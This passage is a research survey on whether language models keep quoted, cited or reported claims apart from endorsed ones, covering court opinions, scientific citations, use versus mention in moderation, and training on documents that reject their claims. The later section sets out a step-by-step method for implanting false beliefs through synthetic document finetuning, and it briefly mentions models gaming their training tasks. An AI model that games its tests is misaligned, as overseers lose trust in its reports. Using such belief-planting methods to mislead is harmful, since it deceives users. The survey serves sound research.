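5. Make a second version of each case in which the two opinions exchange roles, so that the real dissent becomes the majority.

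In the second version, the correct answer about the holding is reversed. A model that reads the judgment properly should change its answer, but one that relies on memory, or on whichever argument it finds more convincing, would give the same answer to both. Researchers would need to edit the exchanged passages carefully, because phrases such as "we affirm" and "my colleagues in the majority" also show who is speaking. They should also put the dissent first in half the copies, since position can affect a model's answer.

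Blair-Stanek and Van Durme estimate that about 13,000 appeals decisions since 1950 meet their criteria, enough for a much larger test. But two-to-one appeals, with three judges and a clear majority, rarely present the problem in *Alvarez*, where lawyers have to work out what the law is from a plurality and a concurrence that reached the same result for different reasons. Testing models on that problem would require a separate set of Supreme Court cases, disguised in the same way.

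## Can models tell a scientific paper's own claims from those it cites?

Scientific papers usually mark other people's claims with a citation and their own with "we", but these signs are less reliable than the line at the top of a court opinion. In a 2022 test, an older model's most common labelling mistake was treating a claim from the background literature as the authors' own. Nobody seems to have published a count of these mistakes for current models. Recent studies have mostly measured a different error, in which a model credits the right authors with a broader conclusion than they drew.

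### Several voices in one paper

Suppose a researcher called Okafor publishes a study of street closures in 2025. These invented sentences come from different parts of it.

| Sentence | Whose claim it is | Okafor's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Small shops depend on people passing by. | Background consensus | Certain |
| Smith (2019) argues that closing a street to cars reduces shops' takings. | A rival's | None |
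| We expected takings to fall on streets far from a car park. | Okafor's hypothesis | Dropped after the results |
| Takings did not fall on the 12 closed streets we studied. | Okafor's finding | Certain |
| Our data do not support Smith's claim. | Okafor's verdict | Doubts Smith's claim |

Okafor didn't discover what the first sentence says, though it has no citation, and no longer believes the third, though it begins with "we". The claim could also be true even if the data don't support it, because 12 streets may be too few to show the effect.

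A later paper could misuse Okafor's study in several ways.

| Later citation | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Closing a street to cars reduces takings (Okafor, 2025). | Credits Okafor with Smith's claim |
| Closing a street to cars does not reduce takings (Okafor, 2025). | Extends a finding about 12 streets to all streets |
| Okafor (2025) disproved Smith's claim. | Turns "do not support" into a refutation |
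| Smith argued that closures reduce takings (Okafor, 2025). | True, but cites Smith second-hand |

The first error is easy to make because the paper states Smith's claim in full, while the verdict only refers back to it. A search for passages about closures and takings could retrieve the sentence about Smith without the verdict. If a model then dropped "Smith argues", it would repeat the mistake of the legal tools that reported a losing argument as a court's decision.

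### From zones to own and reported claims

In 1999 Simone Teufel introduced argumentative zoning, which sorts the sentences of a paper by their rhetorical role, such as background, aim or contrast with other work. Teufel and Moens automated it in 2002 with hand-chosen features and a simple statistical classifier, and later versions covered chemistry and biology. But a sentence's role doesn't always show whose claim it contains. If Okafor writes "Our data do not support Smith's claim", the sentence is a contrast that involves both Smith's view and Okafor's.

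Sci-Arg, a 2018 collection of 40 computer graphics papers, labels stretches of text, often shorter than a sentence, as own claims, background claims or data. In *Full-Text Argumentation Mining on Scientific Publications*, Binder, Verma and Hennig (2022) trained a system built on SciBERT, a version of BERT for scientific text, on 30 of these papers and tested it on nine. Most of its errors came from failing to find the right stretch of text. Of the errors where it found the right stretch but chose the wrong label, 48% were background claims labelled as own claims.

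Three labels allow six kinds of confusion, so 48% for one of them is a lot. Part of the reason may be that Sci-Arg has 5,849 own claims and only 3,224 background claims, which makes "own" the better guess when a system is unsure. Binder and colleagues found three main causes, starting with the most frequent:

1. One or two background claims stood among many own claims, or where a run of one kind met a run of the other.
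2. Other text split the claim in two, and the system missed part of it.
3. The background claim mentioned the authors, as in a drawback of an earlier model "for our application".

If Okafor restated Smith's claim in the middle of a discussion of the new results, it would be an example of the first.

*Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (Verma, Lüking and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair of labels. An Own Claim concerns the authors' work, and a Reported Claim is one they attribute to earlier research. The researchers chose 50 papers on sentiment analysis, the task of telling whether a text is positive or negative. They considered only sentences that named something specific, such as a dataset or a method, to keep the work manageable. Four specialists read 300 of these sentences, discarded six and found claims in 113. Three of them had independently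 judged the same 60 sentences, and their agreement on which contained a claim was 0.80, where 1 is perfect.

Three open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, then did the same task. Their majority vote reached an F1 of 86.4. A much smaller DeBERTa model trained on their votes scored 87.7, which is not significantly different. Qwen found only 42% of the claims in abstracts and conclusions, but 76% of those in the results and later sections, so a tool that used Qwen alone would often miss a paper's main findings.

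These scores measure whether a sentence contains a claim, not whose claim it is. Verma and colleagues give no figures for how often the models, or the annotators, confused Own Claims with Reported Claims. Their data could hardly show this anyway, because only about ten of the 199 claims in the 113 sentences were reported. A program that labelled every claim "own" would be right 95% of the time. The choice of sentences partly explains the imbalance, as 250 of the 300 came from abstracts, conclusions, results and the sections after them. Only 35 came from introductions and reviews of related work, where papers discuss other people's research most. The 2022 result on Sci-Arg therefore remains the best evidence on which of the two labels systems more often mistake for the other.

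### Claims that a paper only passes on

Current models sometimes mistake results that a paper cites for the paper's own. *HUGO-CS* (2026) describes a dataset of cold spray experiments that a language model extracted from published papers. Cold spray is a way of coating surfaces by firing metal powder at them. The model recorded two tensile strength measurements from one paper as new experiments, but the paper was summarising results from Xie and colleagues. The numbers were correct, so a check that looked for them in the text would pass. A database that also included the paper by Xie and colleagues could count the same experiments twice.

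Some researchers try to prevent the problem by hiding text from the model. *Highlighting Case Studies in LLM Literature Review of Interdisciplinary System Science* (2025) supplied only a paper's abstract and introduction when asking where the study had taken place. The researchers were concerned that a model might not know whether a detail belonged to the paper's own study or to one it cited. Their approach removes many mentions of other studies, but introductions usually contain some.

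Other systems are designed to drop the source. *SciClaims* (2025), which extracts and checks biomedical claims, prompts the model to rephrase any reference to a study as a general claim. This helps if the next step is to search for evidence about the claim. But Smith's claim and Okafor's finding would appear in the same form, and the output wouldn't show that Okafor's paper supports only one of them.

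People also cite papers for claims that the papers only repeat from other sources. Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, checked 3,063 citations and labelled 82 "indirect", meaning the cited paper had taken the information from elsewhere. The true number is probably higher, because a citation with several faults received only the label for the most serious one. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* gives a rate of 10.4% for improper second-hand citations across seven earlier studies.

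Sarol and colleagues counted indirect citations as accurate when they tested models, because the content was often right. A model's score therefore didn't drop if it ignored the difference between what a paper found and what it repeated. GPT-4 did badly even on the other errors, with an F1 of 80 for accurate citations and 9 for inaccurate ones.

### Summaries that claim more than the paper

A summary can name the right authors and still misreport their conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without specifying how many members it applied to, stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

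| Change | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| From a specific group to a category | Two weekly doses of dulaglutide beat a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide is effective and safe for young people with type 2 diabetes |
| From past to present | Coffee did not cause significantly more early heartbeats | Coffee does not significantly increase early heartbeats |
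| From description to advice | The results support the use of the Mediterranean diet | Doctors should consider the diet as a preferred option |

The next table shows the percentage of each model's summaries that had a broad conclusion. The models summarized 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had one. The prompts asked for a plain summary, told the model to work step by step, or told it to avoid inaccuracies.

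| Model | Plain | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries broader in every model here except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation. They also found that newer models tended to do worse, with some exceptions. ChatGPT-4.5 scored 41 with the plain prompt, and none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts.

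The percentages don't measure how serious the changes were. Each case counts as one broad conclusion, even though dropping the doses and the 26 weeks could mislead a doctor and few readers would notice the change of tense in the coffee example.

For 100 full medical articles, the researchers also had summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. If 40% of the experts' summaries had been broad, that odds ratio would imply 76% for the models, which is about twice as likely, not "five times as likely" as the ratio is often read. Other human writers, such as those in a university press office, might exaggerate more than these experts did.

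### The right authors, the wrong strength

In the dulaglutide example, the model credited the right researchers but made their conclusion firmer and broader than it was. The sentence that gives Smith's claim to Okafor can be corrected by changing the name, but the dulaglutide summary needs its doses, time limit and comparison with a placebo restored. Losing a hedge when shortening a note is the same kind of error as the one in the dulaglutide summary.

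Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with the original text's conclusions, without assessing whether the evidence justified them. A summary that broadened a conclusion would therefore count as an error even if the broader claim were true, and one that faithfully repeated an exaggerated abstract would pass. Their test measures whether a model accurately reports how broad a conclusion the authors endorsed.

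Human authors make this error too. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, describe a 2011 study that found published studies had used anywhere from 1 to 96 focus groups. Another paper cited it as recommending a number, but the study's authors had made no recommendation. When they checked 205 articles that referred to their study, they found that 50.7% had presented a description as a recommendation.

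Models may also overstate findings because of how they interpret them or which part of the paper they read. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared two leading models with scientists and ordinary readers, and suggests that models interpret unquantified conclusions more broadly than authors intend. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a model usually rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. That study used one model and a few journals from one publisher, but the finding is relevant because many research tools can read only the abstract of a paywalled paper.

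### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's test on the models of late 2026. The closest evidence is in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026). Zyskind asked models whether anyone had already studied a given research question. One question was whether a model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they would share. GPT-6 Sol replied that this had substantially been done, but the paper it cited had tested other privacy settings and used far more of each person's history.

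To measure such overstatements, Zyskind graded how much of the question the model said a paper had covered in each answer, then compared this grade with a separate check of the paper. For 40 questions from newly accepted conference papers, the models described a cited paper as a full or near-full answer 43 times, and 34 of these descriptions were wrong. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions. In a larger set of altered questions, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet rejected 120 of their own 138 wrong descriptions.

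Models could therefore usually tell how far a paper went towards answering a research question, but didn't use that judgment when writing ordinary answers. More capable models may not avoid this problem. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately whether a question was open, but their ordinary answers fell further short of those judgments. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the 40 new questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its answers. Summarising a single paper is different because there is no research question to compare the paper with.

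Liu and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 1,453 citations, most of them with planted errors. All the models were good at telling correct citations from incorrect ones, with F1 scores above 89 when averaged over the two groups. They were much worse at identifying over-generalisation as the error, with scores from 28 to 53. How to repair a citation depends on whether the author, the scope or a number is wrong. None of the study's nine error types covers a claim that the cited paper merely reports from someone else.

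### Finding the right paper to cite

Many citation benchmarks test whether a model can find the paper that a passage refers to, not whether it can tell a paper's own claims from those it cites. For *CiteME*, Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2024) took 130 excerpts from machine learning papers and removed the citation from each. An agent built on GPT-4o, which could search for papers and read them, identified the right paper 35.3% of the time. People did so 69.7% of the time, with at most two minutes per excerpt. The researchers had excluded every excerpt that GPT-4o could answer from memory, so the comparison favours people somewhat. *CiteGuard* (2025) extends this agent by letting it search inside papers for evidence.

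A model could name Okafor's paper correctly in such a test and still treat Okafor as agreeing with Smith, or it could recognize the disagreement but fail to find the paper. The two skills overlap when an excerpt mentions several people's work. In one excerpt that the GPT-4o agent got wrong, the writer credits Reed and colleagues with generating images from text, and cites another paper for the type of model they used. The agent searched for Reed's name and topic, although the missing citation was for the other paper.

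## Which instructions and labels help a model keep quoted and endorsed views apart?

People who can't retrain a model can still change its instructions and how they present documents to it. The best evidence that this helps comes from a 2024 study of replies to hate speech and misinformation. Explaining the difference between using words and mentioning them in GPT-4's prompt removed more than half of its false alarms. But the replies mentioned harmful claims to oppose them, so a model could have done well by treating every repeated claim as one the writer rejects.

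### The 2024 study of use and mention

Gligorić and colleagues took 1,826 pairs of texts from existing collections, each with a post that uses harmful language and a reply that mentions it. For example, one post calls Covid vaccines "an experimental gene therapy", and the reply says this claim is inaccurate. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech. The replies to misinformation came from real social media posts and from recruited participants. On average, the longest run of text shared by a post and its reply was 3.4 words. Two annotators checked 160 of the texts and confirmed that the posts used the harmful language and the replies only mentioned it.

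In the first of two tasks, the prompt gave the models definitions of use and mention and asked which one a text contained. In the second, the prompt asked whether a text was hateful, or whether it was misinformation, and did not bring up quotation. The table shows the percentage of texts that two of the models got wrong.

| Model and subject | Mentions taken for use | Uses taken for mention | Replies flagged as harmful | Harmful posts missed |
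|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, hate speech | 20.0 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4, misinformation | 23.4 | 3.9 | 10.2 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, hate speech | 6.8 | 20.0 | 11.1 | 22.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, misinformation | 8.1 | 49.8 | 22.1 | 13.9 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "mention" so readily that it gave this answer for half of the posts that actually spread misinformation. That is the only reason it seems better than GPT-4 at recognising mentions.

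Errors on the two tasks tended to go together. GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for use and 4.5% of those it had recognised as mentions. This gap was clear for misinformation, but for hate speech alone it was small enough to be due to chance. The gap also doesn't prove that one error caused the other, since a confusing reply could produce both.

GPT-4 flagged replies to misinformation more often when they contained quotation marks (25.0%) than when they didn't (9.8%). Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people who quote word for word tend to repeat harsher language, and that the model reacts to that language.

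The rate of false flags also depended on which group was under attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 14.2% of replies defending Jews as hateful, but only 0.4% of those defending migrants. It also flagged 98.1% of the hateful posts about Jews, but only 53.6% of those about migrants. The model was less likely to label anything about migrants hateful, so its lower rate of false flags doesn't show that it was better at distinguishing replies defending migrants from attacks on them.

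### What the better prompts changed

Gligorić and colleagues then tried three changes to the second task's prompt. One added five labelled examples (three hateful posts and two replies). Another explained that a text is not hateful if it mentions hateful language to debunk it. The third combined a fuller definition with the examples and asked the model to think step by step. In its worked examples, the verdict comes after reasoning about whether the language is used or mentioned. The table shows GPT-4's results in percent.

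| Prompt | Replies to hate speech flagged | Hateful posts caught | Replies to misinformation flagged | Misinformation caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9 | 80.0 | 10.2 | 92.0 |
| With examples | 5.0 | 79.8 | 5.3 | 86.1 |
| With a definition | 5.4 | 79.8 | 7.3 | 89.6 |
| With both, step by step | 1.6 | 77.6 | 4.2 | 89.6 |

The combined prompt cut false alarms by 83% for hate speech and 59% for misinformation, but GPT-4 also caught about 3% fewer harmful posts of each kind. That drop in false alarms is better evidence that confusing use with mention causes false alarms, because the researchers changed the instructions and kept the texts the same. They didn't test step-by-step reasoning without the definition and examples, so its separate effect is unknown.

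Detection fell more for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With the combined prompt, its false alarms on misinformation fell by 73%, but it also caught 27% less of the real misinformation.

### Do definitions help other models?

Nobody seems to have repeated the study on models from 2025 or 2026. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) comes closest, with a test in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The test includes 72 pairs of sentences with the same insult, such as "She was called [slur]" and "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong", along with other pairs and neutral sentences. An unnamed leading model labelled all 416 sentences correctly, but that model had helped write the test, and the researchers did not run an independent model.

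The labels also don't quite match the distinction between use and mention. "She was called [slur]" reports someone else's words, but the test counts it as misogynistic because the sentence doesn't condemn the insult. The model's output described two sentence patterns of this kind as borderline.

Definitions have had mixed effects on smaller models. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tried many definitions of hate speech on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Flan-T5. On two of three datasets, Llama 3 did best with no definition. It beat the other two models on one of these datasets, but still misjudged 93.75% of sentences like "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!"

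Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, studied a related problem, in which the same slur can be an insult or, within the group it targets, an expression of pride. They used 300 posts labelled by members of the relevant communities. Adding definitions of the two uses to the prompt improved the labels from GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but worsened those from Llama 3 and WildChat, another small model.

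The definitions had a stronger effect on the reasons the models gave, which used many words from the prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion". "Reclamatory" became one of the most distinctive terms in explanations of why a slur was an insult, even though it means the opposite. A model can therefore use the right vocabulary in its explanation without applying the distinction.

A model may also keep using its own definition of a term when the prompt gives a different one. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) describes an experiment by Alloula and colleagues in which models judged texts under altered definitions of safety. Following the new definitions would have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the models changed about 5%. They responded to the new definitions more than twice as strongly when the prompt presented the task as neutral classification.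 It may therefore help to ask a model to sort claims by source before asking whether they are harmful or true, though nobody has tested this on quotation.

### Four approaches and what they assume

Giving a model a definition is the easiest of four ways to help it without training. The others are to have it reason about each source in turn, to mark who is speaking in each part of the text, and to have it list the claims and their sources before it answers.

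| Approach | What it assumes | Extra cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the distinction | The model can apply a definition it is given | A few sentences in the prompt | The model becomes more lenient about everything |
| Reason source by source | The text shows who holds each claim | A longer answer | The model skips an unnamed source, or the author |
| Tag segments | The tags are correct | A person or program to write the tags | The model trusts a wrong tag |
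| Extract claims first | Each claim makes sense outside its paragraph | At least one extra pass over the text | Later steps inherit early errors |

Reasoning source by source has had the least testing. The combined prompt of Gligorić and colleagues is the closest to this approach, but it has the model answer only one question about each short text. For an article, the model needs to identify who makes each claim, where the text says so, and whether the author accepts the claim, rejects it or leaves it open.

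Tags work well when they are accurate. In the Korean news experiments, people's labels for each segment helped far more than a small model's. *Rhetorical-Role-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Legal Question Answering over Indian Supreme Court Judgments* (2026) describes a system in which a model labels each sentence of a court decision by its role, such as a party's argument, a lower court's ruling or the reason for the decision. The system groups neighbouring sentences that share a role and searches these groups for passages that answer a question. This could prevent it from reporting a losing argument as the law, unless the model mislabels the argument as the court's own reasoning.

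### Extracting claims before answering

The fourth approach turns a text into triples, each with a source, a claim and that source's commitment to it. Here is an invented article in four sentences:

1. Dana Orr says the closure has killed trade on Mill Street.
2. "It was the roadworks, not the closure," says the surveyor Ruth Pell.
3. She is right.
4. The council should keep the street closed to cars.

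"She" refers to Pell, so the author quotes Pell to agree with her. A model that took "she" to mean Orr would produce the triples in the last column.

| Source | Claim | Correct commitment | If "she" means Orr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orr | The closure killed trade | True | True |
| Pell | The roadworks killed trade, not the closure | True | True |
| Author | The closure killed trade | False | True |
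| Author | The roadworks killed trade, not the closure | True | False |
| Author | The council should keep the street closed to cars | True | True |

Misreading one pronoun reverses two of the five entries. If a second step is given only the table, its output might be that the author accepts the damage to trade but still wants the cars kept out. Nothing in that answer would make a reader suspicious, because the position is coherent. The third sentence is easy to skip because it never mentions trade, but without it the author would seem to take no side between Orr and Pell.

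*Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a system for summarising several documents. The risks it lists include this kind of pronoun error and the possibility that a quotation may not support the claim extracted from it. The system therefore stores each claim with an exact quotation, which an ordinary program finds in the document. In the example, the author's view of the roadworks would be stored with "She is right", and a checker could go back to the document to see who "she" was. Finding the quotation shows only that the document contains those words, so the system checks separately whether they support the claim.

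In *Actors, Frames and Arguments*, Su, Pierrehumbert and Leippold (2026) applied extraction to 4,143 financial news articles about climate change. Gemini 2.5 Flash first listed the people and organisations in an article, with each one's stance and a supporting quotation. It then identified how the article framed the issue and what argument it contained. It scored an F1 of about 82 on the first step, measured against volunteers' labels for 2,000 articles.

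The researchers examined 150 of the pipeline's mistakes, and 32% involved confusion about who was speaking. For instance, the model often merged the speakers in phrases like "BlackRock and several market analysts said" into a single source. Such mistakes could affect later steps. When the researchers gave RoBERTa, a much smaller model, the correct results of earlier steps, its F1 score for framing rose from 50 to 63. They didn't measure how much Gemini's own early errors affected later steps, or test whether Gemini would have done as well with a single prompt for all the steps.

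The design of the table can also exclude a view before the model reads the text. The labelling rules of Su and colleagues leave out "analysts" and "critics" unless the text ties them to a named body, so a steelman from an unnamed advocate would have no entry. *Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Capture Political Viewpoints* (2025) defines a claim as a statement that an article attributes to an individual, which leaves out whatever the journalist asserts. Both designs suit research on who gets quoted in the news, but finding an article's own conclusion requires entries for the author and for unnamed sources. *FactAppeal* (2025) has rules that would help with unnamed sources, since its annotators mark a source even when the text says only "sources say", and mark each source separately when a sentence has several.

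### Overcorrection

A model overcorrects when it treats claims as merely reported so readily that it misses real endorsement. GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop in correctly detected misinformation is one sign of this. Mistral showed another when Melis and colleagues added an exception for attacks on a person's traits, ideas or opinions to their definition of hate speech. Its error rate on harmless texts that look hateful fell from 35% to 23%, but its error rate on two kinds of disguised or unusual hate speech rose from about 20% to 29%. The exception did not mention quotation, so Mistral had probably become more lenient in general without getting better at distinguishing quoted views from endorsed ones.

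An instruction can raise a model's score without making it much better at telling reclaimed slurs from insults. Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma, a model built for moderation, that reclaimed slurs did not break the rules, and its F1 for recognising them rose from 45 to 64. But about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that labelled every post as reclaimed would have scored 74 (2 × 59 / 159). With the instruction, ShieldGemma's estimate of how likely a post was to break the rules fell by 13 points for reclaimed slurs and 6 points for insults. The bigger drop for reclaimed slurs suggests that the model separated the two slightly better, but the drop for insults means that more of them could get through.

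Scoring sentences in pairs shows when a model excuses too much. Yadav and Bhardwaj gave credit only when a model labelled both sentences in a pair correctly, so a model that excused everything would get half the sentences right but none of the pairs. Their best simple classifier excused all 72 sentences that condemned an insult, but also 14 of the 72 that used one.

Even paired scores don't detect a reader who assumes that every quotation is there to be refuted. Such a reader would wrongly say that the four-sentence article's author rejects Pell's explanation. Gligorić and colleagues' instruction doesn't require that mistake, since it excuses harmful language only when the text debunks it. But both replies among its examples criticize what they repeat, and a model may learn more from the examples than from the wording. The researchers also warn that their prompt could let through harmful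 posts written to look like counterspeech.

*Reading Between the Citations* (2026) labels what one scientific paper says about another as critique, adoption, benchmark or neutral, which separates citing a paper to build on it from citing it to object. A prompt for labelling quotations in articles could offer similar choices, with an example of each. To test the prompt, researchers could put each quotation into three texts that are identical except that one agrees with it, one rejects it and one only reports it. They would count the model as correct only if it gets all three right.

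## What does a model learn from training documents that reject the claims they contain?

A model that reads a document labelled as false in its prompt can usually tell you that it's false. But in experiments from 2025, models trained on documents that all opened with such a label still came to believe plausible false claims. The labels made a clear difference only for absurd claims. Later experiments got models to learn a claim together with its status, mostly by changing the training procedure rather than the wording of the documents.

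### Why training differs from reading

During training on the Mill Street essay, the model predicts each word from the words before it, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the average error:

*loss = −(1/T) × sum of log P(word t, given all the earlier words)*

Here *T* is the number of words. Every word has equal weight, so improving the prediction of "The closure has killed trade here" lowers the loss as much as an equal improvement on the rebuttal.

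The earlier words are still available while the model predicts the later ones, so it could learn that the claim is Orr's and that the author rejects it. But it could also learn to produce the claim in one context and the rejection in another, without linking the two. Either would help it predict the essay, and the difference appears only later, when someone asks whether closing streets hurts trade.

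This question matters to developers because they increasingly write training documents to shape what models believe and value. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) lists several projects that mix such documents into the early stages of training to instil values. In one project, *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave. Two models later given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

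Training a model on documents that only discuss a behaviour can change how often the model does it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary experiments with documents that discussed Claude's tendency to game its training tasks but did not demonstrate it. Training on these documents could make the behaviour either more or less common.

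### How to implant a false claim

Synthetic document finetuning makes it possible to study what a model absorbs, because researchers choose the claims and know what every document said. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the following procedure on Llama 3.3 70B, usually with one false claim at a time:

1. They start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true.
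2. A language model plans many kinds of document set in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, then writes and revises them.
3. The researchers put a short tag at the top of each document and leave the tag out of the loss.
4. They train the model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The tag and the web pages make the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. Belief typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, which average about 500 tokens each.

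The researchers measured belief by whether a model used the claim, defended it and represented it internally like a true statement. One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the correct temperature is 350°F). The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. They also told the model that it had been trained on something false and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

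Trained models generally passed these tests. When the researchers put a claim in the prompt instead, the model used it in its answers but often abandoned it when challenged. Training therefore had a deeper effect than prompting, except on claims that contradict basic knowledge. The table shows the four kinds of claim and the result of a strict test of whether a probe could separate implanted false claims from true statements in Llama 3.1 8B.

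| Kind of claim | Example | Could the probe detect the false claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event the training data covers | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
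| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The probe's detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim, because the probe may have picked up quirks of the generated documents, which used words expressing surprise far more often than web pages do. The behavioural tests also disagreed at times. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A forum post, *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs. "Believes" is therefore best understood here as shorthand for how a model behaves across such tests.

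An implanted belief may not have every effect its designers want. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking, or gaming the tests used in training, as compatible with good behaviour. A model that believed this was meant to be able to learn to game tests without starting to misbehave more widely, but the paper reports that the documents did not provide this protection.

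### Notices that a document is false

Slocum and colleagues then used notices to tell the model outright that its training documents were false. Some notices said only that somebody had written the document to make language models believe something untrue. Longer ones summarised the false account and identified its errors. In other versions, they replaced the documents with conversations between a user and an assistant, or told the model to pretend that the claim was true.

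| What the training text contained | Egregious claims | More plausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Document with a short notice | Belief weakened | Little or no effect |
| Document with a detailed notice | Belief weakened | Little or no effect |
| Conversation with a notice | Belief weakened | No effect |
| Document with an instruction to pretend | Belief prevented | Belief substantially lower on one test |
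| Conversation with an instruction to pretend | Belief prevented | Belief prevented |

When Slocum and colleagues asked the model directly whether the documents were trustworthy, it identified the notices and recognised that the documents were false. The experiment can't show whether the model failed to apply this ability during training or applied it and absorbed the claims anyway.

The longer notices worked no better than the short ones on plausible claims, and neither did one that called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". So the notices' short length doesn't seem to explain their limited effect on these claims, even though a sentence or two makes up only a small part of a 500-token document and of its loss.

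The instruction to pretend worked much better, even though the researchers removed it before testing the model. They suggest that training with the instruction changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. This is plausible because a model told to pretend can already produce the false answers by following the instruction, so training has less to change. A notice that a document is false gives the model no such reason to expect the claims that follow.

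After the notice, each of these 40,000 documents supports the false claim for the rest of its length. The Mill Street essay instead quotes Orr briefly, gives reasons to doubt her, and states a different conclusion. The experiment is therefore better evidence about disclaimers on persuasive text than about rebuttals, which give the model another view to learn.

Another proposal, from *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025), is to train a model on false claims paired with fact-checkers' corrections, so that it learns to reject the claim or supply the correction. This trains the model to respond in a particular way, whereas the notices didn't specify how it should treat a false document.

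### Learning which sources to trust

Models might also learn from experience which kinds of text to believe. Researchers began to report evidence for this in 2023, and *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) describes it in full. In implicit meta-learning, earlier training changes how much a model learns from later text, even though no one designed it to.

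The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases and wrote definitions of the form "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two random strings, which stood for two sources. Training had two stages:

1. The model saw definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. One source's definitions always fitted the answers, so that xyz, defined as Cleopatra, was a queen. The other source's definitions never did.
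2. The model saw new definitions from both sources, with no answers to check them against.

When the researchers asked about the new aliases, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters relied more on definitions from the source that had been reliable. The strings had no meaning of their own, so the model must have learned this difference in the first stage. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets such results as the model inferring each source's reliability from its training data.

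The effect was small, and it appeared only when the person's name came at the end of the definition. In one test, definitions from a source the model had never seen worked better than those from the reliable source, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They used only toy datasets. Even in the first stage, the model learned some of the unreliable definitions, although this could make its answers worse.

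Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran a small side experiment closer to ordinary rejection, in which negation within the sentence had only a partial effect. They replaced the random strings with "is" and "is not" and trained the model on definitions alone. When asked whom an alias stood for, the model had learned more from the "is" definitions. Its answers about details such as the country where the person had lived showed no such difference.

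Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect with more natural signs of reliability. They rewrote their training documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, but this made little difference to how much models believed the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. When a prompt contains contradictory tables, however, models prefer one from a government source to one from a social media user. The results are compatible because the tables offered a choice between two answers, while all the training documents supported the same claim.

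### Training with source labels

If a model could identify the document it learned a claim from, readers could at least check the source. In 2024, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues gave each training document an identifier and taught a model to cite it (*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*). They used TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and 100,000 documents that each combined facts about several fictional people.

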